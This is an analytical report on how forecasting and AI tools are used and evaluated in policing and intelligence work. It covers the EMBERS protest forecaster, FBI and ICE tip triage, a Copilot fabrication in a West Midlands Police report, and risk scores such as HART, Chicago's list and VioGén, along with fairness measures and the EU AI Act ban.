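### From a stream of messages to a warning

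EMBERS forecast protests and other civil unrest in ten Latin American countries, and began issuing warnings in November 2012. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid for it. The system's builders describe the steps that most systems of this kind follow in some form in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014).

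The system collected tweets, news articles, blogs, Facebook event pages and economic data such as exchange rates, at 200 to 2,000 messages a second. One of its five models kept only tweets with at least three terms from a list of 614 words, 192 phrases and the names of politicians and parties. Another looked for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date, and ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets. A trained classifier then estimated what kind of protest it would be and who would take part.

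The next step is to look for bursts. If a word appears in an average of 200 tweets a day with a standard deviation of 40, a day with 320 is three standard deviations above average and deserves attention. EMBERS put daily word counts into a regression that estimated the probability of unrest in each country.

A fixed list of search words misses new grievances, so another model built its own list. It searched for a few words such as "protest" and "march", added other words that were unusually common in the results, and searched again. The list usually settled after three to five rounds. In 2014 this method picked up Venezuelan protests over a shortage of toilet paper. The model grouped the tweets it found, using modularity and other methods, and a classifier selected the groups that justified a warning.

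Warnings were hard to map. Only about 5 per cent of tweets carried coordinates, and those came from smartphone owners, who tended to be better off. For the rest, EMBERS relied on users' profiles and on place names in the text. Place names could be ambiguous, since a news article may name the reporter's city and the newspaper's home town as well as the site of the protest. EMBERS then removed duplicates, suppressed warnings that it predicted would be poor and sent out about 40 warnings a day by email.

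### How EMBERS scored against real protests

EMBERS has the fullest published evaluation of any such system. It sent its warnings before the outcomes were known, and the nonprofit research organisation MITRE scored them without the builders' involvement. MITRE's analysts listed the protests that leading newspapers had reported. A warning could match a protest if it gave the right country, predicted a date within seven days of the actual one, and was sent before the day of the newspaper report. Each warning could match only one protest. A matched warning then earned up to one point each for the date, the place, the type of protest and the group taking part.

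Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, reported these results, with IARPA's targets in brackets:

| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 59% (50%) | 94% (65%) | 87% (80%) |
| Recall | 80% (50%) | 65% (65%) | 79% (80%) |
| Quality, out of 4 | 2.57 (3.0) | 3.1 (3.25) | 3.4 (3.5) |
| Days ahead of the news | 3.9 (1) | 7.5 (3) | 9.8 (7) |

The rules for matching warnings to protests were generous, so EMBERS's high precision and recall do not show that it predicted the right places. In a country with one protest every day, a program that issued one warning a day for a random city could match every protest and score 100 per cent on both measures. Its quality score would be lower, because a warning for the wrong part of the country earns only a third of a point for place. Quality was the only measure on which EMBERS missed its target every time.

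A better test compares EMBERS with a simple program that predicted protests at the rate of the past three months. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher on quality, and about 1.0 higher when a forecast also had to be within 300 kilometres of a protest to count as a match. EMBERS was therefore better at forecasting protests, especially where they would happen, but much of its high precision and recall came from how common protests were.

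The results also varied by country. In figures from 2014, EMBERS matched every recorded protest in Brazil, but only 45 per cent of its warnings there were right. In Colombia, 94 per cent of its warnings were right, but it matched only 59 per cent of recorded protests. Each warning could match only one protest, so these figures mean that EMBERS sent more than two warnings per recorded protest in Brazil and about 0.6 in Colombia. Analysts could adjust how many warnings they got. Muthiah and colleagues found that some preferred to receive many and sort them by hand, while others wanted only the most reliable.

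Lead times are measured from the warning to the day a newspaper reported the protest, not the day it happened, so a warning sent during a protest could count as a day early.

### What EMBERS missed

EMBERS was best at finding protests that somebody had announced. During the huge Brazilian protests of June 2013, about 68 per cent of its warnings came from the model that looked for calls to protest. EMBERS tracked the movement's later growth but missed its start, which followed a rise in bus fares. Muthiah and colleagues argue that software can detect a grievance without being able to identify which event will set off a protest, and that forecasting the start of truly unforeseen events, such as the rise of Islamic State, may not be feasible.

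Some of EMBERS's other errors came from failing to read dates. In early 2015 the team switched to a new program for reading dates and adapted it to Portuguese by translating its Spanish rules. The translation worked badly, and EMBERS failed to forecast the sharp rise in Brazilian protests that March. In Mexico it predicted a nationwide protest for 1 December 2014 but missed the cities involved and the scale. Protesters had written the date as the hashtag #1Dmx, which the software couldn't read. People who wanted to hide their plans could deliberately write dates in ways the software can't read.

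These results don't reliably show how well software would find planned attacks. The ten countries had hundreds of protests a month, and organisers publicise protests because they want people to come. Attacks are far rarer, and most attackers have reason to keep quiet. Protest is also usually lawful, and a government could use the forecasts to suppress it. Muthiah and colleagues acknowledge that risk but argue that the remedy is accountable government, not a ban on the research. They also suggest that forecasts could lead governments to answer grievances sooner.

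Newer tools often look for people instead of events. 404 Media's *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media* reports that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses software, including Fivecast ONYX, to identify people of interest from public posts. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory also lists "Open Source and Social Media Analysis", according to Nextgov. Such tools can't be tested against a monthly list of protests, and nobody publishes a corresponding list of people who really were dangerous.

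### How the FBI scores tips

The FBI began using its tip-scoring program on 5 September 2019, according to the Department of Justice. The program predicts a tip's "lead value", which covers referrals to other agencies, threats to life, and new entries in Guardian, the bureau's system for tracking threats.

FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* is based on internal emails obtained through a records request. In September 2019 an FBI computer specialist wrote that MITRE, the organisation that scored EMBERS, had its algorithms "up and running" on the bureau's servers. The bureau still had to choose its thresholds. The specialist described two tips that "would have been closed in the new workflow". Reviewers had marked these tips in some way, but the FBI redacted the details. The specialist expected the software to spare staff repeated reviews of "junk tips" but warned that it would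 not catch everything: "There will undoubtedly be cases like this once this goes live."

The email is good evidence that the FBI knew about misses before launch. It isn't enough to calculate a miss rate, because the sample was "very small", according to the specialist, and its size and the contents of the two tips aren't public. The email also doesn't prove that nobody would have read those tips. Jacqueline Maguire, a senior FBI official, later said that a person still assesses every tip, and the email's complaint about "multiple reviews" would fit a change from several reviews to one.

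Maguire's assurance is harder to reconcile with how the FBI handles social media. The FBI forwards only posts that score above its threshold, so unless that practice had changed, she must not have been counting the other posts as tips.

The FBI could measure its misses among phone tips fairly easily. People review all of them, so it could check how many of the tips that proved serious had received a low score. For posts below the threshold, staff would have to read a large random sample. If they read 3,000 and found no threats, up to 1 in 1,000 of the discarded posts could still be threats (with 95 per cent confidence), which is up to 1,000 missed threats in a million discarded posts. Reading 300,000 without finding one would reduce that limit to about ten. Staff could sample more efficiently by reading the most posts just below the threshold, where most of a useful model's misses would be,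 and weighting the results accordingly.

The FBI may have done something like this. The Justice Department's inventory records that the FBI has access to the program's code and can test and audit it. But much of the material FedScoop received was blacked out, including a section on "scores" that may cover the program's performance, and the FBI declined to answer questions. The FBI's 2020 privacy assessment of the tip database doesn't mention AI. In January 2026, FedScoop reported that none of the FBI's deployed high-impact AI uses had completed the risk management steps that federal rules require. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, sees an obvious gain in efficiency but wants to know whether the software consistently moves tips about certain kinds of people to the front.

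### The attacks that AI is said to have prevented

In May 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, credited AI with preventing two school shootings. He wrote in a Fox News article that the bureau's process for handling tips had helped it stop a man plotting a mass shooting at a North Carolina preschool. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel credits AI with stopping attacks* quotes him crediting a tip from "private-sector partners who are building out AI infrastructure" in the second case, in New York.

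The Department of Justice's *Carteret County Man Arrested After Threatening to “Shoot Up” Black Children* (2025) appears to describe the North Carolina case. A man posted threats on YouTube on 26 and 27 August 2025, including one to shoot 20 Black children at a preschool. Google reported the threats to the FBI's tip centre on 31 August, and officers arrested him the next day. According to Fox News, Google had already linked the account to an email address, phone numbers and a street address. The Department of Justice's *Newport Man Sentenced to 2 Years* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty to communicating online threats and received two years in prison.

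The threat was real and the FBI acted quickly. The prosecutor said the arrest had prevented a shooting, though neither press release mentions a weapon or any preparations. Neither mentions AI, but software may well have moved Google's report up a long queue, since the FBI receives thousands of tips a week. A Google report quoting an explicit threat to kill children might have gone to the front anyway, and a simple search for "shoot" would have flagged it. To show what the score added, the FBI would have to release the score and an estimate of how long the report would have waited without it.

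Even if AI deserves full credit for both cases, we cannot calculate its error rate from them. Recall would be 67 per cent if the FBI had received tips about three planned school attacks, but 5 per cent if it had received tips about 40. Precision depends on how many harmless tips also got high scores, which is also unknown. An agency has good reason to publicise its successes, whereas a miss may become public only after an attack, and a false alarm may never become public.

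### Language models that summarise tips

A scoring program can put a tip in the wrong place in the queue, but it doesn't change the tip's text. Language models write new text, so they can also change what a reviewer believes the tip said. The most useful of the FBI's language tools may be the one that compares a new tip with other open cases, because two vague tips about the same person may be alarming together.

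More is public about the Palantir tool that ICE, the immigration police, has used on tips from its website since 2 May 2025. According to DHS, it summarizes tips in English, whatever language they were written in, and recommends a case category from a fixed list. It runs on commercial language models without extra training on ICE's data. The stated benefits are that staff can find tips in urgent categories sooner and get the gist before they read the details.

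The model can choose only from a fixed list of categories, but it can still choose the wrong one. If it files a tip about forced labour as a routine immigration complaint, the tip might wait longer. A summary can also leave out a detail or a doubt, so that "my neighbour says he might have a gun" becomes "subject has a gun". Analysts can check the summary against the original, and for tips in other languages they can click a button for a translation of the sender's account. An analyst who doesn't read the language would then be checking one machine-generated text against another. ICE classes the tool as not high-impact, which is defensible if analysts read every tip before acting, but much less so if they rely on the summary when they are busy. The inventory entry gives no accuracy figure.

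Patel writes that the FBI's models translate with "roughly 80% accuracy", which lets linguists concentrate on the other 20 per cent. He doesn't say whether the figure refers to words, sentences or whole documents. This division of labour works only if the software can flag which 20 per cent it got wrong. If it can't, linguists have to check everything or accept that some errors will get through.

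### The football match that Copilot invented

A British case shows what can happen when generated text enters an intelligence report without a proper check. On 16 October 2025, Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group, which advises on public events, decided that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not get tickets for a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended this. After heavy public criticism, the group arranged to reconsider the decision on 24 October and asked the police to put their evidence in writing.

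The police report stated that Maccabi Tel Aviv's last match in Britain was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke (2026), reports that one interviewee traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force hadn't used AI. According to the AI Incident Database's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026), he then apologised to the committee, confirmed that the match came from Copilot and said he had believed it came from a Google search.

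The evidence does not establish that Copilot caused the fans' ban. The group made its original decision eight days before the police submitted the report, after oral briefings that did not mention the invented match. Cooke believes the inaccuracies in the force's documents were already in commanders' minds when they recommended the ban, so the match may have had some influence. But it was one of eight inaccuracies he listed in the report, and he did not attribute the other seven to AI.

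Several of those seven were more damaging and concerned disorder around Maccabi Tel Aviv's match in Amsterdam in November 2024. The police report said that Maccabi fans had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river". Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report also said that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors the number was 1,200. It turned a report of an assault on one taxi driver into "serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers".

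Cooke's main explanation was that confirmation bias led the force to give too much weight to evidence that the fans were dangerous. He found no evidence that antisemitism contributed. He also found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no role in preparing the report. Football fixtures are quick to look up, so an ordinary check would have caught the invented fixture. The force apologised and said that its errors were unintentional.

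AI may have contributed to more of the errors than Cooke's letter suggests. Harris (2026), in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*, reports that the Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence and concluded that Copilot had led to further inaccurate claims. Because the evidence is confidential, outsiders can't tell how many of the errors came from AI and how many from the officers.

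The inspectorate's full report followed in September 2026. It recommends that chief constables put robust quality checks on any intelligence product made with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work. The police watchdog is investigating Guildford, who has left the force, and three others for possible gross misconduct.

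### Financial records and traffic stops

The US Border Patrol units that became public in September 2026 search records about individuals rather than read messages. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* revealed their name, Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. The outlet identified teams in two of the Border Patrol's 20 sectors, Spokane and Laredo. CBP, the Border Patrol's parent agency, would not say whether there are more.

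The best-documented case comes from a document that a defendant received during his prosecution. In May a Border Patrol agent reviewed databases on him as he drove across Montana and noted "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". The agent also checked his criminal history and passed the information to the state's highway patrol. An officer then stopped him, officially for an obstructed number plate. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* reports that police charged him with drunk or drugged driving and later with possessing marijuana, found in the vehicle, with intent to distribute it.

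It isn't clear that machine learning was used. Techdirt describes bulk bank records going into an algorithm, but that is the writer's inference, and the agent's account would also fit a person searching databases by hand. CBP refused to tell 404 Media what financial activity it monitors, whether it gets warrants or how its analysis works.

An earlier Border Patrol programme does use an algorithm. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025), an Associated Press investigation carried by PBS, found that cameras record number plates across the country and software flags vehicles by their origin, destination and route. The San Antonio Observer describes two drivers stopped under the programme. Deputies held one at the roadside for more than an hour after an overnight work trip, searched his car and found nothing. Officers arrested the other on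 suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying cash, which was a normal part of his job. Prosecutors never charged him, but his employer spent about $20,000 clearing his name.

The Montana stop led to a drugs charge and these two did not, but three cases are too few to show how often the flags are right. That rate is harder to find when police give a different reason for the stop. If they find nothing, they may record only a routine stop over a number plate, and nobody would count it as a false positive. To calculate precision, the Border Patrol would need local police to report the result of every stop its analysts prompted, including those where the driver was let go.

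## What audits found about risk scores for individuals

More is known about several police systems that score named people than about the Border Patrol's flags, because researchers, inspectors or plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the records and could see what happened after people were scored. Such systems are less common than the debate about them suggests. In *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, a 2024 talk to the National Academies, Hollywood said almost none were in use, though all his examples were American.

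### How HART sorted people in custody

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with the University of Cambridge to help custody officers, who decide whether to prosecute a suspect. HART classed each suspect as high, moderate or low risk based on the offences it predicted they would commit over the next two years. High risk meant a serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence, moderate risk meant only lesser offences, and low risk meant none.

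The risk class mattered because suspects rated moderate risk could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that spared them prosecution if they completed it. Suspects rated high risk were ineligible, according to *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* by Fair Trials, which campaigns for a ban on such tools.

The fullest account of the model is by Sheena Urwin, who was head of criminal justice at the force. *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) describes HART as a random forest of 509 decision trees that learned from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. Most of its 34 inputs concerned past offending, such as the number of earlier violent offences and the years since the last one. The others included age, gender, the number of police intelligence reports on the person, the first part of the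 postcode and a code for the type of neighbourhood, supplied by the company Experian. Ethnicity was not an input, but one of Experian's neighbourhood categories was called "Asian Heritage".

HART's builders grew each decision tree from a random selection of cases and inputs. Each tree voted for a risk rating, and HART gave the rating with the most votes. One man was rated low by a margin of two votes, with 198 trees voting low, 196 moderate and 115 high. Police arrested him 148 days later for arson with intent to endanger life and for wounding. A court found him not guilty, but Urwin's test relied on arrests rather than convictions, so it still counted his case as a serious offence that HART had missed.

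Durham's police regarded a low rating for someone who went on to commit a serious offence as the most dangerous error. The builders of a random forest can give such errors extra weight during training, but this produces more false alarms, which for a suspect could mean prosecution instead of rehabilitation.

### What the validation found

Urwin tested HART on all 14,882 custody events from 2013, none of which were in the model's training data, and checked what each suspect did in the following two years. The table shows her results converted to rates per 1,000 events.

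| HART's forecast | Serious offence | Lesser offence | No offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 63 | 100 | 22 | 185 |
| Moderate | 49 | 325 | 136 | 510 |
| Low | 7 | 58 | 240 | 305 |
| Total | 119 | 483 | 398 | 1,000 |

HART put people in the right risk class 62.8 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent if everybody had been rated moderate. For the high class, precision was 34 per cent and recall was 53 per cent, well below the 48.5 and 72.6 per cent estimated from the model's training data. Urwin points out that offending had changed, with a steep rise in recorded sexual offences.

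Urwin concluded that the force could be 98 per cent sure of avoiding the most dangerous error, because only 2.4 per cent of the suspects rated low were later arrested for a serious offence. That is well below the 12 per cent for all suspects, but it leaves out the serious offenders whom HART rated moderate, the rating that qualified suspects for Checkpoint. HART rated nearly half of the serious offenders low or moderate.

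IT Pro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* reported that predictions for high-risk suspects were right 88 per cent of the time. In Urwin's data, 88 per cent of suspects rated high risk were arrested for any later offence, but only 34 per cent were arrested for a serious one, which is what the rating was supposed to predict.

Urwin also found that HART had become more cautious on the new data, judging by its most extreme errors. For every person rated low who committed a serious offence, 3.1 people rated high committed no offence, up from 2.2. But HART's ratings had become less cautious on the choice between high and not high. The ratio of people wrongly rated high to serious offenders not rated high fell from 2.8 to 2.2.

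Some of HART's misses occurred because it used only Durham's own records. In one case, 454 of the model's 509 decision trees classified a man as low risk, although two other police forces had recorded him in connection with domestic abuse and drugs. Durham's officers could look up those records, which were not available to HART. Police arrested him for rape 87 days later but took no further action.

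### HART against custody officers

In a trial from September 2016 to October 2017, custody officers and HART made separate forecasts about the same people. Overall, HART was right 53.8 per cent of the time and the officers 52.2 per cent, according to Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. The gap was wider for low-risk forecasts, where HART was right 78.8 per cent of the time and the officers 66.5 per cent. Thompson also reports that HART identified 89.8 per cent of serious reoffenders, which is hard to reconcile with the 53 per cent in Urwin's test unless the higher figure includes people rated moderate risk.

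Fair Trials is slightly unfair to call HART's 53.8 per cent accuracy "no better than a guess, or flipping a coin", because HART had to choose among three classes. But the officers were almost as accurate, partly because they favoured the safe middle class. Early results in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) show that 61.4 per cent of the officers' forecasts were moderate, and that they agreed with HART only 55.5 per cent of the time.

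Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, argue that even a minor improvement in accuracy, reliability and fairness can justify a tool, because the alternative is human judgement with biases that nobody can inspect. They cite a review of 31 studies in which tools were generally more accurate than unstructured judgement. HART's overall advantage was minor, at 1.6 percentage points. According to Thompson, Durham stopped using the tool in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep refreshing it and to meet ethical and legal standards. Fair Trials says Durham stopped using it in 2021.

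By then HART had made about 22,000 assessments of some 12,200 people and produced 3,292 high-risk ratings. If precision was the same as in Urwin's test, about 2,200 of those ratings were false alarms. The force has not released figures on how many suspects it charged or diverted after an assessment, so the effect of those errors is unknown.

### Chicago's list of 426 names

Chicago's Strategic Subject List began as a forecast of who would be killed. Its first version used two inputs. The first was the number of homicide victims who had previously been arrested with the subject. The second was the number who had previously been arrested with one of the subject's co-arrestees. In March 2013, police commanders received a list of 426 people with high scores, after headquarters staff had made some changes.

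*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND evaluation of the pilot, compared listed people over one year with unlisted people who had similar scores and arrest records. Listed people were no less likely to be victims of a shooting or a homicide. They were an estimated 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but this could be due to chance, because the estimate is based on nine arrests among listed people and five in the comparison group, and it was the only clear difference among five outcomes.

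The police department offered another explanation, that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. This may have helped to solve crimes, but the list had been created to forecast who was in danger. Saunders and colleagues found no evidence that the list reduced the city's homicides, which were already falling.

The researchers couldn't tell whether the idea had failed or the police had hardly tried it. Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names, and at the management meetings the researchers attended, more than two-thirds of the presentations did not mention the list. Most districts simply told officers to contact the people on it.

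The people on the list were at high risk, but the list was of little use for predicting who would be killed. Homicide was about 230 times as common among them as among residents with no criminal record. Only three of the 426 were among the city's 405 homicide victims that year, so precision and recall were both under 1 per cent. The developers later reported that, of the 400 people an improved version ranked highest, 29 per cent were involved in gun violence within 18 months.

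Chicago police told Fortune (2016) that the program had "evolved greatly" since the version RAND tested and that it used no data on race. But according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions two to five.

### What Chicago's inspector general found

By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. The later versions scored everyone whom police had arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, but left out people with no arrests, even if they had been shot. The inputs included age at the latest arrest, arrests for violence and weapons, and past injuries from shootings. The inspector general found that the scores were unreliable, partly because the police didn't update them between August 2016 and January 2019. As a result, people who had stayed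 out of trouble kept their old scores, and newly arrested people had none. For a small share of people, the data contained obvious errors, such as crimes dated after the person's death.

The models also counted arrests that had not led to a conviction. An arrest could therefore raise the score of someone a court had acquitted, and under a police order that person could face harsher charges if arrested again. The inspector general recommended that any future model treat arrests that led to a conviction differently from those that did not.

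Any sworn officer could look up a score, but few had received training on what it meant. Police records listed 16.3 per cent of the people with scores as confirmed gang members, while one district commander thought about 95 per cent were gang members or associates. The county sheriff had access to the scores, and prosecutors and the mayor's office sometimes received them, although senior staff told the inspectors that no outside agency could see them.

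Hollywood argues that the public misunderstood the models, which mostly predicted victims and never led to a well-defined programme of intervention. He still found them unsuitable for police work, because people are at risk of being shot for many different reasons and an officer can't tell from a score which one applies. But critics had some basis for their fears, because police orders allowed commanders to use a high score as one of ten criteria for selecting people for tougher prosecution.

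Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Chicago resident, learned he was on the list when a police commander visited him in 2013. He had several arrests but only one minor conviction, according to Knight Science Journalism. Officers told him he was more likely than 99.9 per cent of the city's population to be shot or connected to a shooting, according to Open Casebook. He was later shot twice. Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice* says this happened because the police visits made people suspect him of informing. One case can't prove that, but if the article is right, the forecast helped cause the shootings, and an accuracy test would still count it as correct.

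### Pasco County's visits

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used a much simpler score. According to Hollywood, people got points for arrests and for being suspected of crimes, and their totals were reduced with age and time since the last arrest. Deputies then visited the people with the highest totals, whom the office called prolific offenders. A separate programme flagged schoolchildren as "at risk". Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program* reports that a single D grade in a semester, three or four absences in a quarter, or having been the victim of certain crimes was enough.

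The Institute for Justice (2021), a law firm that sued the sheriff on behalf of four residents, said deputies arrived unannounced and wrote tickets for tall grass or missing house numbers if families did not cooperate. A former deputy said the orders were to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue". One of the four residents was Darlene Deegan, whose son was addicted to opioids and whom the program had flagged. Deputies came to her house repeatedly over three years to ask where he was, and she received $3,000 in fines, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024). The Tampa Bay Times counted more than 12,500 checks on people the program had selected, according to Brewminate.

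The sheriff settled in December 2024, just before the trial. Wilson (2024), writing for the plaintiffs' law firm in *Case Closed*, reports that the sheriff admitted the program had repeatedly violated the Constitution and promised never to resume it. An insurance fund for Florida sheriffs paid $105,000, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*.

Most of this evidence comes from the plaintiffs and from journalists who were looking for abuses. Hollywood cites a federally sponsored assessment that found little further police action against the average person on the list. Both accounts can be true, because the average could be low even if police gave a few families relentless attention. The admission concerned what deputies did, and a more accurate score would not have made their visits lawful.

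### VioGén and the danger of a low score

In Chicago and Pasco County, the complaints were mainly about high scores. Spain's VioGén system is meant to protect women who report violence by a partner or former partner, so its most serious errors are scores that are too low. An officer answers questions about the attack, the abuser and the woman's circumstances, and a formula estimates the risk of further violence. The risk level determines the minimum protection, which ranges from occasional contact to a constant guard. Officers can raise the level, but The New York Times reported in 2024 that they accepted the software's result about 95 per cent of the time.

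According to the newspaper, partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women whose cases VioGén had assessed since 2007. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk, the levels that received the least protection. Of the 92,000 active cases, 83 per cent had such ratings. If that share was similar in earlier years, killings were about four times as frequent per case at the higher levels, so the score did separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones.

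Supporters reply that VioGén also directs protection to the women who need it most. If that protection prevents violence, a high score looks like a false alarm, which makes errors hard to count, as with patrols sent where crime is forecast. The fourfold difference may therefore understate how well the score ranks danger. But this doesn't excuse the low scores given to women who were later killed, because more protection might have saved them.

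Replacing the formula with an officer's judgement would not necessarily reduce the misses. In most British forces, officers use a questionnaire called DASH and then grade the risk to a victim of domestic abuse. Turner, Medina and Brown found in *Dashing Hopes?* that the officers' predictions were little better than random. Kent and colleagues point out that the form was designed to guide a conversation, but the grade determines who gets specialist support, so in practice the grade is used as a forecast.

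### Amnesty's study of British forces

Amnesty International UK based its 2025 study on freedom of information requests to police forces, interviews and group discussions. One tool Amnesty cites lets London's Metropolitan Police profile individuals using intelligence reports, even if they have never committed an offence. Another, an Essex model for knife crime and violence, uses data on people's associates, mental health and drug use. Amnesty argues that these tools amount to racial profiling and undermine the presumption of innocence. It wants a broader ban than the EU's, which covers only some predictions about individuals.

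The requests are good evidence of which tools exist and what data they use. The interviews show what being profiled is like, including for young people whom officers stopped because they were on a database that nobody would name. Neither method can measure how often the tools are wrong about people. The only error rate in Amnesty's summary is for a West Midlands tool that predicts places, which was wrong eight times out of ten. As with other place forecasts, that rate means little without the size of the areas and the length of the forecast.

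Amnesty also cites differences in stop and search. In the West Midlands in 2024, police stopped 10.3 of every 1,000 Black people and 2.3 of every 1,000 white people, a ratio of about 4.5. The national rates that Amnesty gives for the year to March 2023 were 24.5 and 5.9, a similar ratio of 4.2. These figures show a large racial disparity in British policing, which is a good reason to distrust data drawn from it. But they don't show that the software made the disparity worse. That would require comparing similar places with and without the software.

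The National Police Chiefs' Council replied in Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing* that the public would expect police to concentrate on areas with the most reported crime. It said it was improving its data and that forces must explain or reform any racial disparity in the use of their powers. The council defended hot spot patrols but said little about scores for individuals. Daragh Murray, a law lecturer interviewed by Amnesty, considers such scores more harmful because they apply correlations found in groups to a particular person.

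Britain's justice ministry has studied whether combining police and justice records could improve forecasts of who would kill. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about the study, which officials first called the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". The ministry said the study was for research only and used data on people with at least one conviction. Statewatch said the documents also covered victims and sensitive information about mental health, addiction and self-harm. The base rate for any such forecast would be even lower than Chicago's, because homicide is much rarer in England and Wales.

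### Why two measures of fairness conflict

Whether a score is biased depends partly on which errors are compared. A score is well calibrated for two groups if the same rating means the same risk in both. Many people would also expect harmless members of both groups to be equally likely to be wrongly flagged. A score generally cannot meet both conditions when the groups have different base rates.

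Suppose a tool rates 1,000 people in each of two groups. In both groups, 50 per cent of those rated high later offend, as do 10 per cent of those rated low. The groups differ only in how many people get each rating.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 400 | 100 |
| of whom offend | 200 | 50 |
| Rated low | 600 | 900 |
| of whom offend | 60 | 90 |
| Base rate | 26% | 14% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 740 (27%) | 50 of 860 (6%) |
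| Offenders missed | 60 of 260 (23%) | 90 of 140 (64%) |

A rating means the same thing in both groups, but people in group A who would not offend are more than four times as likely to be rated high as those in group B. The tool could equalise the false positive rates by giving a high rating to another 202 people from group B's low class. About 20 of them would offend and 182 would not, which would raise group B's false positive rate to 27 per cent. But then only 70 of the 302 people rated high in group B would offend, or 23 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in group A. An officer would need to know a person's group to interpret a high rating.

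The dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for estimating the risk of reoffending, centred on this conflict. Journalists at ProPublica found in 2016 that it produced more false positives for Black defendants and more false negatives for white ones. Its maker replied that the two groups had different rates of recorded reoffending. As Kent and colleagues explain, both can be correct. The maker's reply is weaker if the recorded rates differ because police treat the groups differently, since a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still misestimate how likely people are to reoffend.

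Kent and colleagues argue that the choice between the two measures of fairness should depend on how a rating is used. Extra false alarms may be acceptable if they lead to an offer of support for victims of domestic abuse, but not if they keep people in custody before trial. Police can only make that choice if they know the error rates for each group. Urwin's data on HART had 95 variables, including age, gender and type of neighbourhood, but not ethnicity, so she could not test whether HART was fair between ethnic groups by either measure.

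## What the law permits and forbids

Most laws set no standard of accuracy for police software, so a risk score can have a high error rate and still be lawful. The laws instead govern which data police may use, how much suspicion police need before acting and who has to check the result. The European Union also bans one kind of prediction.

### What Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act bans

The EU's 2024 AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(d) forbids selling, deploying or using an AI system to predict the risk of "a natural person committing a criminal offence" if the prediction rests "solely" on profiling that person or on assessing their "personality traits and characteristics".

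Each phrase limits the ban. "A natural person" means a human being, so the ban doesn't cover predictions about companies. "Committing" excludes predictions of who will become a victim. A score like Chicago's is therefore a borderline case, because it covered shooters and victims together. "Profiling" means automatically evaluating something about a person from personal data, such as their behaviour, reliability or movements. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car among its examples of characteristics.

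The ban also applies only to AI systems, which the Act defines as software that infers how to produce its output. The preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules people wrote. The Pasco County sheriff's points system would therefore probably fall outside the ban, even though it led to harm.

In Article 5(1)(d), "solely" describes what the prediction is based on, whereas in data protection law it usually means that no person took part in a decision. If software scores a man only on his address, debts and car, an officer's approval doesn't make the score lawful. A score that also draws on objective facts about a crime may fall outside the ban. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which are not binding, such facts must be real and substantial, so a developer can't avoid the ban by adding a token input.

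The article also exempts software that supports a person's assessment of whether somebody was involved in a crime, provided the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Police therefore can't use a score to pick a suspect and then look for evidence to justify the choice. But if a camera has recorded a man leaving a burgled house, detectives may use software to look for similar burglaries.

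HART, the Durham custody tool, would have been a harder case. Police had arrested everyone it scored, so they usually had some facts about the suspected offence. But HART predicted future offences, and the exception covers only crimes that the facts already point to. Durham police could have argued that HART did not rely "solely" on profiling because it also used criminal records. It is unclear from the wording whether that argument would succeed.

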